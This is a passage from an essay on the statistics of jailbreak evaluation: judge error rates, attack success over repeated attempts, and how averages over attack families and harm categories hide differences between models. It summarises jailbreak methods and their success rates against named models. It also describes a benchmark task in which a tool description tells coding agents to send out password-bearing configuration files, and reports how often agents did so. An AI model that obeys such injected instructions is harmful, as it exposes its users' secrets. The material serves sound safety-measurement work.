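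Those figures make judges look less accurate than they would on an ordinary benchmark, because people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This excludes the plain refusals that make up most of a typical test, which most judges classify correctly. I would not expect judges to perform at chance on a full benchmark, but the variation between models is harder to dismiss, since the labelling procedure was the same for all of them. Combining judges didn't solve the problem. On several of the harmful behaviours tested, the judges almost unanimously gave the wrong verdict.

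### Requests that can't separate two models

Even with a perfect judge, a benchmark can mismeasure safety if its requests aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly forbidden requests from an earlier study that had reported ASRs above 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on political activities. They checked the ten political requests against OpenAI's usage policy and found that complying would clearly violate the policy for one, was borderline for seven, and was clearly acceptable for two. Many of the ten begin with "Can you", so a model could say yes and ask for details without producing anything forbidden. Another category includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

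Models C and D from the last section each failed on ten of 200 requests. If C's ten resemble the dating-app request and D's ten are about malware, the scores are still equal, although C may have done nothing wrong. Developers also differ on what a model should refuse. Beyer and colleagues note that AdvBench includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some places, and they recommend using only requests that most or all developers would want refused.

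Requests that every model answers, or every model refuses, also pull scores together. Suppose that all models answer 20 of 200 requests because they are harmless, and refuse another 140 because they are so blunt. Only the remaining 40 can separate one model from another. If one model fails on 4 of those and another on 12, the second fails three times as often on those 40, but the reported ASRs are 12% and 16%. The margin of error on that difference is about 6.8 points, so the models look tied. The gap between the scores equals the gap on the requests that can separate the models multiplied by their share of the test, here 20 points × 0.2 = 4 points.

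Comparing the models request by request helps here because McNemar's test ignores requests on which both models behave alike. Chang and colleagues dealt with a similar problem. Their 150 models tended to refuse the plainest requests and break under the strongest jailbreak templates, so any two models agreed to some extent. For each model, the researchers estimated how strong each template was and how hard each request was to refuse, then subtracted both effects. Models from the same pretraining run were more alike than models that shared only their training data, and the subtraction raised the difference in correlation from 0.210 to 0.525.

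Testers can reasonably delete uninformative requests that are harmless, but a request that every current model refuses could still expose a worse model next year. If the aim is to estimate how often users get harmful help, blunt requests should also appear about as often as people send them.

Choosing requests because they are easy to grade has a similar drawback. *A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes a set of 41 behaviours on which the judges' average accuracy rises from 57% to 70%. Some of that rise is guaranteed, since the researchers picked the behaviours by how accurately the judges graded them. The smaller set may also leave out subtler harms that are harder to judge, such as propaganda.

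### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A tester who knows the TPR and FPR can solve the earlier formula for a:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This gives (0.18 − 0.10)/0.80 = 10% for E and (0.18 − 0.0125)/0.8375 = 20% for F, so the tie disappears. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges.

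To use this correction, the tester has to estimate the grader's TPR and FPR separately for each model, using a sample of that model's replies that people have labelled. If the tester saves effort by pooling the labels and using one TPR and one FPR for both models, both 18% scores are corrected to the same number, so the tie remains even if it is false.

A shared correction can also make a comparison worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges grade two models' answers to biology questions. One judge had a TPR − FPR of 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's, and in biology a shared correction put the wrong model ahead with high apparent confidence. These questions tested knowledge, not safety. Sharing a correction would be safe if a judge's errors depended only on whether a reply was truly a success, but the results above for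 Claude and Qwen3 suggest that this isn't true of safety judges.

Error rates also change with the kind of reply, so a published rate is a poor substitute for fresh labels. Gao's figures imply that HarmBench's classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of failed attacks. Chao and colleagues found a rate of 26.8% for the same classifier on a set that included 100 harmless exchanges chosen because they resembled harmful ones.

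The number of labels needed can be large. In Lee and colleagues' formula, the standard error of the corrected rate includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates:

SE² = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − a)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + a² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)².

Here p is the reported ASR on n requests, and people have labelled m₀ failed attacks and m₁ successful ones. Suppose they label 100 of each for both E and F, or 400 replies in all. With unlimited requests, the 95% interval for the true 10-point difference would run from about 3 to 17 points. With 200 requests per model, it would run from about −2 to 22, so the tester would have good reason to doubt the tie but could not rule it out.

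When attacks rarely succeed, most of the uncertainty about the judge comes from its false positive rate, so it helps to label more failures than successes. Failures are also easier to find. At a true success rate of 10%, people would have to read about 1,000 randomly chosen replies to find 100 successes. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each first and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

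A faster check is to read only the replies that the judge flagged. With 200 requests, the judge would flag about 36 replies per model, of which roughly 18 would be real successes for E and 34 for F. This amounts to multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision, as both Gao and *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommend. It gives 9% for E and 17% for F, close to the true rates, but it can't recover successes that the judge missed. On Gao's data, it would lower the HarmBench classifier's 53% to 44%, close to the human figure of 45%, and leave Qwen2.5-7B's 8% about the same.

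Some researchers already check whether a judge's errors vary across what they are comparing. For *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a study of image-based attacks, an annotator labelled 250 replies from four experimental conditions, with extra borderline cases. Using the human labels would raise the attack success rate by 7.2 points in one condition and lower it by 3.4 points in another. No main ranking changed, but shifts of that size could easily create or remove a tie.

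Maple and colleagues calibrated the automated judge for the MLCommons benchmark on 859 labelled replies from 12 systems, or about 72 per system. That is a reasonable number for developing a judge but too few to estimate its true and false positive rates precisely for each system. Nine people independently labelled the first 40 replies, and one reviewer labelled the rest. None of the replies came from two attacks the team added later.

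Human labels aren't perfect either. Two members of Chang's team independently labelled 1,200 replies as refusals or not, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.65. In Gao's study, the added refusal sentence misled a human annotator twice. Annotators also disagree partly because some count any attempt to comply while others count only useful help, and more labels won't fix that. A judge's TPR and FPR depend on which standard is used, and two models could tie under one standard but be far apart under the other.

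## Why do equal scores come apart when an attacker tries again and again?

Even with well-chosen requests and a perfect judge, you can't predict from a single-attempt score what will happen on the second try, because the chance that a refused request gets through when someone sends it again can vary widely between requests.

Suppose two models, G and H, each have an ASR@1 of 1%. G has a 1% chance of answering any harmful request each time it is sent. H always answers the same 1% of requests and never answers the rest. If an attacker sends each request once, either model answers about one in 100. If the attacker sends each request 100 times, G answers about 63% of the requests at least once, while H still answers only 1%.

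### From one attempt to many

Suppose a request has a chance p of producing a harmful answer each time, and the attempts are independent. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Over a whole set of requests, ASR@1 is the mean of p, and

ASR@k = the mean of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

You have to apply the formula to each request first and then average the results. Nguyen and colleagues show that when p = 1% for a single request, the chance of at least one success is about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 400. They also warn that putting the average chance into the formula generally gives the wrong answer. For H, it would give 63% after 100 attempts, but the correct figure is 1%.

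The difference arises because the first percentage point of risk matters far more than later ones. Over 100 attempts, raising p from 0 to 1% adds 63 percentage points to the chance of at least one success, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds almost nothing. A persistent attacker therefore succeeds on more requests when risk is spread thinly over many of them than when the same total risk is concentrated in a few. If ASR@1 is m, ASR@k is lowest, at m, when the model always answers some requests and never answers the others. It is highest, at 1 − (1 − m)ᵏ, when every request has the same chance of success. With an ASR@1 of 2%, ASR@100 could be anything from 2% to 87%.

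A second attempt per request is already informative. Expanding the formula for k = 2 gives

ASR@2 = 2m − m² − V,

where V is the variance of p across requests, a measure of how unevenly the risk is spread. Two models with the same ASR@1 and different values of V will separate on the second try.

### Two models at 2%

Real models fall between G and H. Statisticians often describe a collection of chances with a beta distribution, which has parameters α and β and a mean of α/(α + β). Beta(2, 98) and Beta(0.1, 4.9) both have a mean of 2%. Under Beta(2, 98), about 95% of requests have a chance between 0.25% and 5.5%. But under Beta(0.1, 4.9), nearly half have a chance below one in 10,000, while about 6% have a chance above one in ten.

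| How the risk is spread | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance for every request | 2% | 18% | 87% | 100% |
| Beta(2, 98) | 2% | 18% | 75% | 99% |
| Beta(0.1, 4.9) | 2% | 11% | 27% | 42% |
| One request in 50 always, the rest never | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

For a beta distribution, the share of requests still unbroken after k attempts has an exact formula:

1 − ASR@k = [Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + k)] / [Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + k)].

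Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. When α is 2, this reduces to β(β + 1)/[(β + k)(β + k + 1)]. For Beta(2, 98), the unbroken share after 100 attempts is therefore (98 × 99)/(198 × 199), or about 25%.

What happens at large k depends almost entirely on the most resistant requests, since the others have already given way. For a very small p, (1 − p)ᵏ is close to e^(−kp), and near zero the beta density is proportional to p^(α − 1). Multiplying the two and integrating over p gives

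1 − ASR@k ≈ C / k^α, where C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β).

The exponent α therefore determines how quickly the unbroken share falls as attempts increase. Ten times as many attempts cut the share by a factor of 100 when α is 2, but by a factor of only 1.26 when α is 0.1. Halving the share takes about 1.4 times as many attempts when α is 2 and 1,024 times as many when α is 0.1.

### Changing the temperature of one model

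Chouldechova and colleagues produced this effect within each of two Llama 2 chat models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, by changing the sampling settings that control how words are selected. They sent each model 100 harmful requests under 49 combinations of settings and drew 49 replies per request under each combination. The success rate for a single attempt (ASR@1) stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 rate (ASR@49) rose with temperature.

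This happened because, as the temperature rose, many requests that used to work became less likely to, and more of the requests that had never worked gained a small chance of working. Suppose one request's chance of success falls from 90% to 70% while ten others rise from zero to 2%. The mean success rate doesn't change. But over 49 attempts, the request at 70% is still practically certain to succeed at least once, and each of the ten now has a 63% chance of doing so.

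So the same weights can have the same ASR@1 at two temperatures but be much easier to exploit at one of them, and a test at temperature zero can't detect this.

Repeating a plain request can also work about as well as a sophisticated jailbreak. An earlier study tried each of 17 jailbreak methods about 50 times per request but sent the plain requests only once. On Llama 2 7B, the plain requests worked 31% of the time, most of the jailbreaks scored below 60%, and the best scored 88%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests to that model 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0, and got at least one successful reply for 83% of them. The two studies used different judges, and some of the requests were harmless, as the last section explained, so 83% overstates the danger. But much of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage could have come from the extra tries.

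### Coding agents that repeat themselves

Retries sometimes make much less difference. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents, which edit files and run programs on a user's behalf, on 212 risky tasks. Each agent combined one of 11 models with one of five harnesses, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. In one task, the agent is asked for a routine error count, but the tool's description also includes an instruction to send the tool the contents of the computer's configuration, including passwords. Programs checked whether the harm had occurred, so the results didn't depend on a language model's judgement.

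Every agent attempted every task four times, starting afresh each time. A task counted only if the agent also completed a harmless version of it in all four runs, because an agent that can't do the work may look safe merely by failing. The researchers then calculated the chance that one, two, three or four runs drawn at random from the four would include at least one harmful run. If one of the four runs was harmful, a random pair would include it half the time.

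| | ASR@1 | ASR@2 | ASR@3 | ASR@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 46.0% | 51.0% | 53.4% | 55.0% |
| If every case had the same chance | 46.0% | 70.8% | 84.3% | 91.5% |

A case here is one task with one model and one harness. In 45% of cases none of the four runs was harmful, and in 37% all four were. If every case had the same 46% chance of a harmful run, those figures would be 8.5% and 4.5%. The variance implied by the formula for ASR@2 is also high, at about 80% of the largest possible for a mean of 46%. On this benchmark, coding agents are much closer to H than to G.

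Part of that variation is between models, because the total combines strong agents with weak ones. The pattern also holds for each model separately, though to different degrees, so two models that nearly tie on single runs can differ over several. GPT-5.5 caused harm in 59.9% of single runs and Qwen3.7-Max in 59.0%, but over four runs the figures were 67.4% and 73.8%. Repeated runs raised Qwen3.7-Max's rate more because it was harmful in some runs and not in others in 30% of its cases, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. Part of the gap may come from differences in the test cases, since GPT-5.5 was missing from one harness and each model had its own set of eligible tasks.

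Retries can also create a tie. Qwen3.8-Max had a lower rate than Claude Opus 4.8 in single runs (16.6% against 19.1%), but after four runs their rates were 25.0% and 25.4%.

These repeats are a mild form of persistence, because nobody reworded the trap between runs and several models ran at temperature zero in one of the harnesses. Feng, Xiong and colleagues caution against reading zero harmful runs out of four as proof that a case is safe. An agent with a 50% chance of causing harm on each run would cause none in four runs about 6% of the time, and one with a 5% chance would cause none about 81% of the time. The curve is flat from one to four runs, but it could still climb over the next thousand if many cases each have a small chance of harm.

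### Forecasting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Best-of-N jailbreaking, which sends a model thousands of slightly altered copies of a request, made models' resistance to repeated attempts a practical concern. Hughes and colleagues introduced the attack in 2024 and found that its results followed a power law for most models. Once the success rate is high, this means that the share of requests for which the attack still fails falls by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in attempts.

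That was odd, because for any single request the chance that every attempt fails should fall exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalyzed data on 159 HarmBench requests and found that this chance did fall exponentially for each request. But some requests were so unlikely to succeed on any one attempt that they kept failing for thousands of attempts, and their slow decline dominated the average. They also proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of per-attempt success chances p is proportional to p^(b − 1) near zero. The beta distribution is one case, with b = α.

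One model, Llama 3 8B, did not follow a power law. Its attack success rate rose faster. Schaeffer and colleagues explained that the attack succeeded on every request within the budget, so there was no group of highly resistant requests to slow the rise in the average success rate.

If the distribution of success chances across requests determines the curve, a tester can estimate that distribution from a modest number of attempts and calculate the rest of the curve. Putting each request's observed success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where k is the number of attempts, gives the wrong result for requests that never succeeded in the sample, because it treats them as unbreakable. A request with a true success chance of 0.3% per attempt has a 74% chance of failing 100 times in a row, but only a 5% chance of failing 1,000 times in a row.

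Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, dealt with this by fitting a beta-binomial distribution, which describes counts of successes when the chances themselves follow a beta distribution. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, developed the idea into a method for jailbreaks called SABER. The tester sends each request n times, counts the successes, and finds the α and β that make the whole set of counts most likely. Zero successes in 100 then counts as evidence of a small chance, which might or might not be zero. The last step starts from the measured ASR@n and projects it to a larger number of attempts, N:

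ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

For the Beta(0.1, 4.9) model above, ASR@100 is 27%, so the formula gives 1 − 0.73 × (0.1)^0.1, or about 42%, after 1,000 attempts. This matches the exact value in the table.

To test SABER, Feng, Liu and colleagues ran three attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini, scored the replies with two judges, and made 10,000 attempts on each of 159 requests to establish the true curves. From 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted ASR@1,000 with an average error of 1.66 points, against 12.04 for the shortcut. At worst, it predicted 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%. It guessed too low more often than too high, which is the worse error for a safety estimate because it makes a model look safer than it is. The beta distribution fitted the counts acceptably in only nine of the 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. Still, an average error below 2 points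 is small enough to reveal many of the differences that ASR@1 does not show.

In the same data, two models swap rank as attempts increase, according to HarmBench's classifier. Under an attack that randomly scrambles and alters the letters of a request, the fitted distributions imply an ASR@1 of about 5% for Llama-3.1-8B and 15% for GPT-4.1-mini. After 1,000 attempts, the measured rates were 97.6% for Llama and 92.6% for GPT-4.1-mini. The fitted curves cross at roughly 50 attempts. Llama's α was 0.81 and GPT-4.1-mini's was 0.37, so Llama had fewer requests with a chance of success close to zero. With the other judge, the implied single-attempt rates were about 3% and 13%, but the two models finished almost level, at 88.0% and 88.6%.

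How a tester divides a fixed number of attempts among requests affects the forecast. In simulations with 10,000 total attempts, the estimate of α was most precise with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests. This fits Miller's point that extra replies can't make up for too few questions. With only 40 requests and 100 attempts on each, SABER's average error rose to 2.9 points.

Projecting much further is risky because the result depends on the shape of the distribution where the data are thinnest. A beta distribution implies that every request eventually succeeds. But if some share π of requests has exactly zero chance of success, for example because a filter always catches them, ASR@k levels off at 1 − π. Feng, Liu and colleagues offer a version of their formula with this ceiling, but no finite run of failures can prove that a request's chance of success is zero rather than one in a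 million.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the chances roughly follow a log-normal distribution rather than a beta distribution. A log-normal's share of near-zero values shrinks faster than any power, so the power-law exponent keeps rising with the number of attempts. In Biroli's data, it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after several hundred. Biroli fitted both distributions to 100 altered copies of each request and predicted the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 copies. The log-normal predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, and the beta predictions by a factor of 1.7 for one small Qwen model and 1.9 for another.

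Small test sets cause a further problem at these budgets. With a few hundred requests, the most resistant one is eventually almost all that is left, and the rest of the curve describes that request. Biroli argues that this kind of effect produced a speed-up that other researchers reported at large budgets.

Biroli's fitted values also show a near-tie between two Qwen2.5 chat models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They imply an ASR@1 of about 5% for each model, but a success rate after 100 attempts of about 97% for the smaller model and 63% for the larger, whose risk is much less evenly spread. These percentages are not rates of real harm. Biroli tuned the noise added to each request separately for each model, and when people checked the smaller model's replies that the main judge had flagged, only 14% were harmful. The forecasts held up under a stricter judge, but the percentages depend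 heavily on which judge is used.

### Attempts that depend on each other, and attackers who run out of them

All these formulas assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) point out that near-duplicate attempts, independent variations and adaptive attacks produce different curves. They recommend fixing the attempt budgets before the test so that nobody can pick the most flattering point afterwards.

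Near-duplicate attempts make a model look more resistant than it is. Suppose half of all possible wordings of a request work 2% of the time and the other half never work, for an average of 1%. A tester who tries 100 randomly chosen wordings has a 63% chance of at least one success. A tester who picks one wording at random and sends it 100 times would also report 100 attempts, but has only a 43% chance, because half the time the chosen wording never works.

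*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports an extreme case from its own experiments, in which one attack turned each request into a single fixed text and the target ran at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. The hundred attempts differed only through tiny variations in how the server batched its work, so taking the best of them revealed little more than a single attempt would have. To check for this problem, the paper recommends reporting the number of distinct replies as a share of all replies. In its main experiments, that share was between 97% and 100%.

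Adaptive attackers depart from the formula in the opposite direction because they learn from each refusal, so their chance of success can rise with each attempt. An ASR@15 calculated from the first-move rate would leave out whatever the attacker learned during the 15-round attacks by Jain and colleagues. Attackers can also apply what they learn from one request to others. ASR@k treats every goal separately, but a person who finds a universal jailbreak on one request will use it on the rest.

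Providers can also cut the attempts short. Suppose a service bans an account after 5% of failed attempts, at random. An attacker with a 1% chance per attempt then succeeds before the ban with probability

p / (p + b − pb) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05 − 0.0005) ≈ 17%,

where b is the chance of a ban after a failure. So G's rate drops from 63% after 100 free attempts to 17% per account, however patient the attacker is. H's rate stays at 1%, since the requests it answers work on the first try. Bans are most useful against exactly the kind of weakness that G has, provided that new accounts are hard to get. An attacker with ten accounts, banned independently, is back up to 84%.

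Rate limits slow an attacker down but don't cap the total number of attempts. At ten messages an hour, 100 attempts take ten hours, which might deter an idle user but not someone planning a serious crime. They offer no protection when an open-weight model runs on the attacker's own computer. The section on cost covers the money and labour each attempt takes.

An attacker also has to recognise a success. This is easy with a phishing email but harder with a chemical procedure, where a confident wrong answer may look right to a novice. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the success rate fell only modestly when they counted just the reply that an automatic scorer picked as most promising, rather than any success among the 49 replies. But that scorer was trained in the same way as the judge, so a person without expertise might do worse. Over many attempts, a faulty judge also adds false successes,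 which raise the reported rate.

### Which of the two models is worse?

G is clearly less safe than H against a patient attacker with one particular goal. Whatever the request, the attacker has a better than even chance of getting an answer from G within 69 attempts, and a 99% chance within about 460. With H, the same attacker has a 99% chance of getting nothing, even after a million attempts. Earlier refusals hardly matter if the attacker needs only one good answer, such as a working method for making a toxin.

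H can be more dangerous than G when an attacker wants harmful output in bulk. If the request that H always answers is for a phishing email, a criminal who sends it 10,000 times gets 10,000 emails from H and would get about 100 from G. ASR@k doesn't measure this difference because it stops counting at the first success. H's weakness is also easy to share. Once someone posts the request online, anyone can get the harmful output on the first try, with no skill and little risk of a ban.

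It also matters which requests H answers. ASR gives every request equal weight, so H would have the same score whether it gave out a recipe for a nerve agent or a rude poem. G would eventually answer both requests. A provider that cares mainly about a handful of catastrophic requests might prefer H after checking that it refuses every one of them. The same check could not show that G is safe, because G could refuse each request during testing and still answer it on a later attempt.

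The two models also need different repairs. H's failures are repeatable, so a developer who finds one can reproduce it, train against it and confirm the fix. G's failures aren't tied to particular requests, so its developer would have to lower the chance of failure on every request or rely on filters and bans. But H's failures are harder to find. A random set of 100 requests would contain none of them 37% of the time, and resending such a set would never reveal one. Sending the same set ten times would almost certainly produce a failure in G.

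If ordinary users ask only once and send the same mix of requests as the benchmark, each model gives them one harmful answer per 100 requests, and ASR@1 is the right figure to compare. A provider worried about determined attackers also needs the success rate over many attempts. On that measure, I would rank G as the more dangerous model for any harm that a single answer can cause.

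## What does an average over attack types and harm types hide?

A persistent attacker can switch methods as well as try again. Testers often account for this by running several kinds of attack and averaging the attack success rates (ASRs), and they average over kinds of harm in the same way. Two models with different weaknesses can then tie because the differences cancel out in the average. Variance decomposition, a standard statistical method, measures how much of the variation in scores comes from such differences in where models are weak.

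### One small model before and after safety training

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, tested ten open-weight models. One was Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and another was Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version of it with extra safety training. Each received 200 harmful requests from HarmBench under three attack families. GCG's computed suffixes require access to the model's weights, while PAIR, in which a second model rewrites the request, does not. JailBroken picks at random from eight kinds of template. Every attack had ten attempts per request and stopped at the first success, as judged by a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers repeated everything with ten random seeds, so the results are averages of ASR@10:

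| | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36% | 98% | 86% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 67% | 75% | 83% | 75.0% |
| Difference (points) | +31 | −23 | −3 | +1.7 |

The safety training made PAIR much less effective and GCG much more effective, but these changes offset each other in the averages, which show no effect or a very slight worsening. The GCG column also describes a weak version of that attack, run for only ten steps when researchers usually run it for hundreds.

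### Splitting the variation into three parts

The six success rates have a mean of 74.2%. Qwen3-4B's average is 0.8 points below that mean, and SafeRL's is 0.8 points above it. Among the attack families, GCG averages 51.5% over the two models, PAIR 86.5% and JailBroken 84.5%, so their effects, or differences from the mean, are −22.7, +12.3 and +10.3 points.

If the model and the attack affected the score separately, you could predict every cell by adding their effects to the mean. For Qwen3-4B under GCG, the prediction is 74.2 − 0.8 − 22.7 = 50.7%. The measured rate was 36%, 14.7 points lower. This difference is the interaction, the part of a score that depends on the specific pairing of model and attack. For Qwen3-4B, the interactions are −14.7 for GCG, +12.3 for PAIR and +2.3 for JailBroken. SafeRL's are the same with the signs reversed.

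The last step is to square each effect and add up the squares over all six cells:

| Source | Calculation | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 6 × 0.83² | 4.2 | 0.2% |
| Attack family | 2 × (22.67² + 12.33² + 10.33²) | 1,545.3 | 67.3% |
| Interaction | 2 × (14.67² + 12.33² + 2.33²) | 745.3 | 32.5% |
| Total | | 2,294.8 | 100% |

The attack family's 67% is the same for both models, so it has no bearing on which is safer. Only the other two rows reflect differences between the models, and the interaction makes up more than 99% of their total. Averaging over attacks therefore hides nearly everything that distinguishes these two models.

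Sampling noise can't explain the interaction. Even if each percentage came from a single pass through 200 requests, noise would contribute only about 15 of its 745. Noise would contribute about 8 to the model row, more than the 4.2 observed, so there is no evidence that the two models' averages differ.

A bigger worry is that the judge can mistake harmless answers for unsafe ones. Ehghaghi and colleagues print an example of a successful PAIR attack on another model. The original request was about pirated downloads, but after nine rewrites it asked for help sharing open-source software, and the judge marked the harmless answer as unsafe. Some of PAIR's 98% may be similar mistakes, and nobody has checked whether the judge made them equally often for the two Qwen models.

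The pattern also holds on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, where the success rates were 28%, 96% and 83% for Qwen3-4B and 63%, 74% and 84% for SafeRL. The model accounts for about 1% of that variation, the attack family for 70% and the interaction between the two for 29%. Some of JailbreakBench's requests come from HarmBench, though, so this isn't a fully independent check.

### Choosing the weights

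A plain average gives each family a weight of one third, but an attacker has no reason to. If g, p and j are the weights on GCG, PAIR and JailBroken, SafeRL's average exceeds Qwen3-4B's by

31g − 23p − 3j points.

If PAIR and JailBroken share the remaining weight equally, the two models tie when GCG's weight, g, is 29.5%. Qwen3-4B is the worse model below that weight, and SafeRL is worse above it. The usual weight of 33.3% is just above the tie, so it makes SafeRL the worse model.

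| Weights (GCG / PAIR / JailBroken) | Qwen3-4B | SafeRL |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 73.3% | 75.0% |
| 50 / 25 / 25 | 64.0% | 73.0% |
| 0 / 50 / 50 | 92.0% | 79.0% |
| All on the attacker's best family | 98% | 83% |

The third row fits a company that runs the model on its own servers and keeps the weights private, so outsiders can't compute GCG suffixes for it directly. They could still compute suffixes on a different open model and reuse them, but this worked for only 15% of requests when Ehghaghi and colleagues tried it on the larger Qwen3-8B.

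The last row is the worst case over families. An attacker who knows which method works best against each model will use PAIR on Qwen3-4B, succeeding on 98% of requests, and JailBroken on SafeRL, succeeding on 83%. By this measure, SafeRL is safer by 15 points, although its average attack success rate was higher.

An attacker who tried all three attack families on each request would succeed on 98–100% of requests to Qwen3-4B and 83–100% of those to SafeRL. If success with one family were independent of success with the others, the rates would be 99.8% and 98.6%, and the safety training would give almost no advantage. In practice, several attacks probably fail on the same requests, which would make SafeRL's rate lower than 98.6%. Calculating the exact rate requires the results for each request, which a table of averages doesn't include.

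### Thirteen attacks instead of three

The interaction is even larger for two commercial models that nearly tie. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. On average, the attacks succeeded 23.2% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 23.6% against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. But ReNeLLM, which hides a harmful request inside a harmless-looking task, succeeded 79.5% of the time against Claude and 27.0% against Gemini. GPTFuzzer, which generates variations on known templates, succeeded 1.0% of the time against Claude and 64.0% against Gemini. For this pair, the model accounts for about 0.01% of the variation in success rates, the attack for 52%, and the interaction between model and attack for 48%.

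Leaving out a single attack can break the tie. Without GPTFuzzer, Claude's average would be 25.0% and Gemini's 20.2%. Without ReNeLLM, Claude's would be 18.5% and Gemini's 23.3%. A tester could make either model look about 5 points safer with one defensible choice of which attacks to run.

These two models were picked because they tie, so the model's share was bound to be tiny. Across all ten models and 13 attacks, the same calculation attributes 37% to the model, 26% to the attack and 37% to the interaction between them. Some models are weaker almost everywhere, so averages are still somewhat informative, but which attack works on which model matters as much as how weak each model is overall.

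How far does a tie extend to attacks that nobody ran? Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, separate two quantities that testers often mix up. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the exact questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider range of similar questions. The same distinction applies to attacks. If only the three tested families matter, the 1.7-point difference between the Qwen models has a margin of error of about 8 points at most, which comes from the choice of requests. If the three families stand for all the methods an attacker might use, the spread between families has to count too:

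standard error = (standard deviation of the differences) / √(number of families) = 27.3/√3 ≈ 15.8 points.

With only three families, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors, or 68 points, either way, so the tie is almost useless for predicting results on a fourth family. For Claude and Gemini, with 13 attacks, the margin is about 17 points. These intervals are only rough because researchers don't choose attacks at random. Even so, running more requests under the same few attacks would hardly narrow them, since most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of attacks.

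### Harms that a model guards unevenly

An average over harm categories can hide differences in the same way. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how much computation the JailBroken attack had used, on average, by the time it succeeded on half of the requests in a category. For SafeRL, harassment and bullying took about five times as much computation as cybercrime. On JailbreakBench, the category that took the most computation took about three times as much as the one that took the least.

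The extra safety training helped unevenly. It most increased the computation an attacker needed for harassment, misinformation and general harm. In cybercrime and illegal activities, the attack achieved more per unit of computation against SafeRL than against the original model. The paper reports the same result for a third category, but identifies it as chemical and biological weapons in the text and as misinformation in a figure caption. This discrepancy matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to release the model.

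Large models have gaps between categories too. On one test in *aiXamine* (2026), a suite of safety and security tests, Grok 3 scored above 90 in two harm categories and below 70 in three others. The gap was smaller for Grok 3's successor.

Results by category on plain requests are a poor guide to results under attack. In the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues found that the share of unsafe replies to plain requests ranged from 1.56% for violent crimes to 20.31% for sexual content. Under attack, the range was only 14.78% (child sexual exploitation) to 22.66% (intellectual property). As a group, the eight systems had much stronger protection on some topics than others, and the attacks removed most of that extra protection. A company concerned mainly with violent crime would have badly underestimated its risk under attack if it had relied on the plain-request figure.

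### A model for individual requests

The decomposition above starts from a tidy grid of percentages. Real test data are messier, because some requests are much harder to refuse than others, some combinations have more requests than others, and human raters differ in strictness. Statisticians usually handle such data with a mixed-effects logistic model. If p is the chance that one attack on one request succeeds, a model suited to this problem is

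ln[p/(1 − p)] = μ + model + family + category + (model × family) + (model × category) + request.

The left side is the log-odds of success, which can take any value, so adding effects never produces a probability below 0 or above 100%. On the right, μ is a baseline, and each other term raises or lowers the log-odds. The terms for models and families are fixed effects, because the tester chose those models and attacks on purpose and wants an estimate for each. The request term is a random effect, because the tester treats the requests as draws from a larger pool and estimates the standard deviation of their effects. If people grade the replies, each rater also gets a random effect.

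The two terms in brackets are the interactions. If they are all close to zero, a single number per model is an adequate summary, since a model that is weaker than another against one attack is weaker against all of them. If they are large, no single number can adequately summarize a model.

Changing the scale can also change which model is weaker on average. In log-odds, Qwen3-4B's three success rates average 1.71 and SafeRL's 1.13, so the original model is now the weaker one. This happens because the gap between 86% and 98% counts for more in log-odds than in percentage points. The shares become 5% for the model, 56% for the attack family and 39% for the interaction. But SafeRL remains weaker under GCG and stronger under PAIR on any scale that keeps the rates in order, so no such rescaling can remove this interaction.

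### What researchers have found with such models

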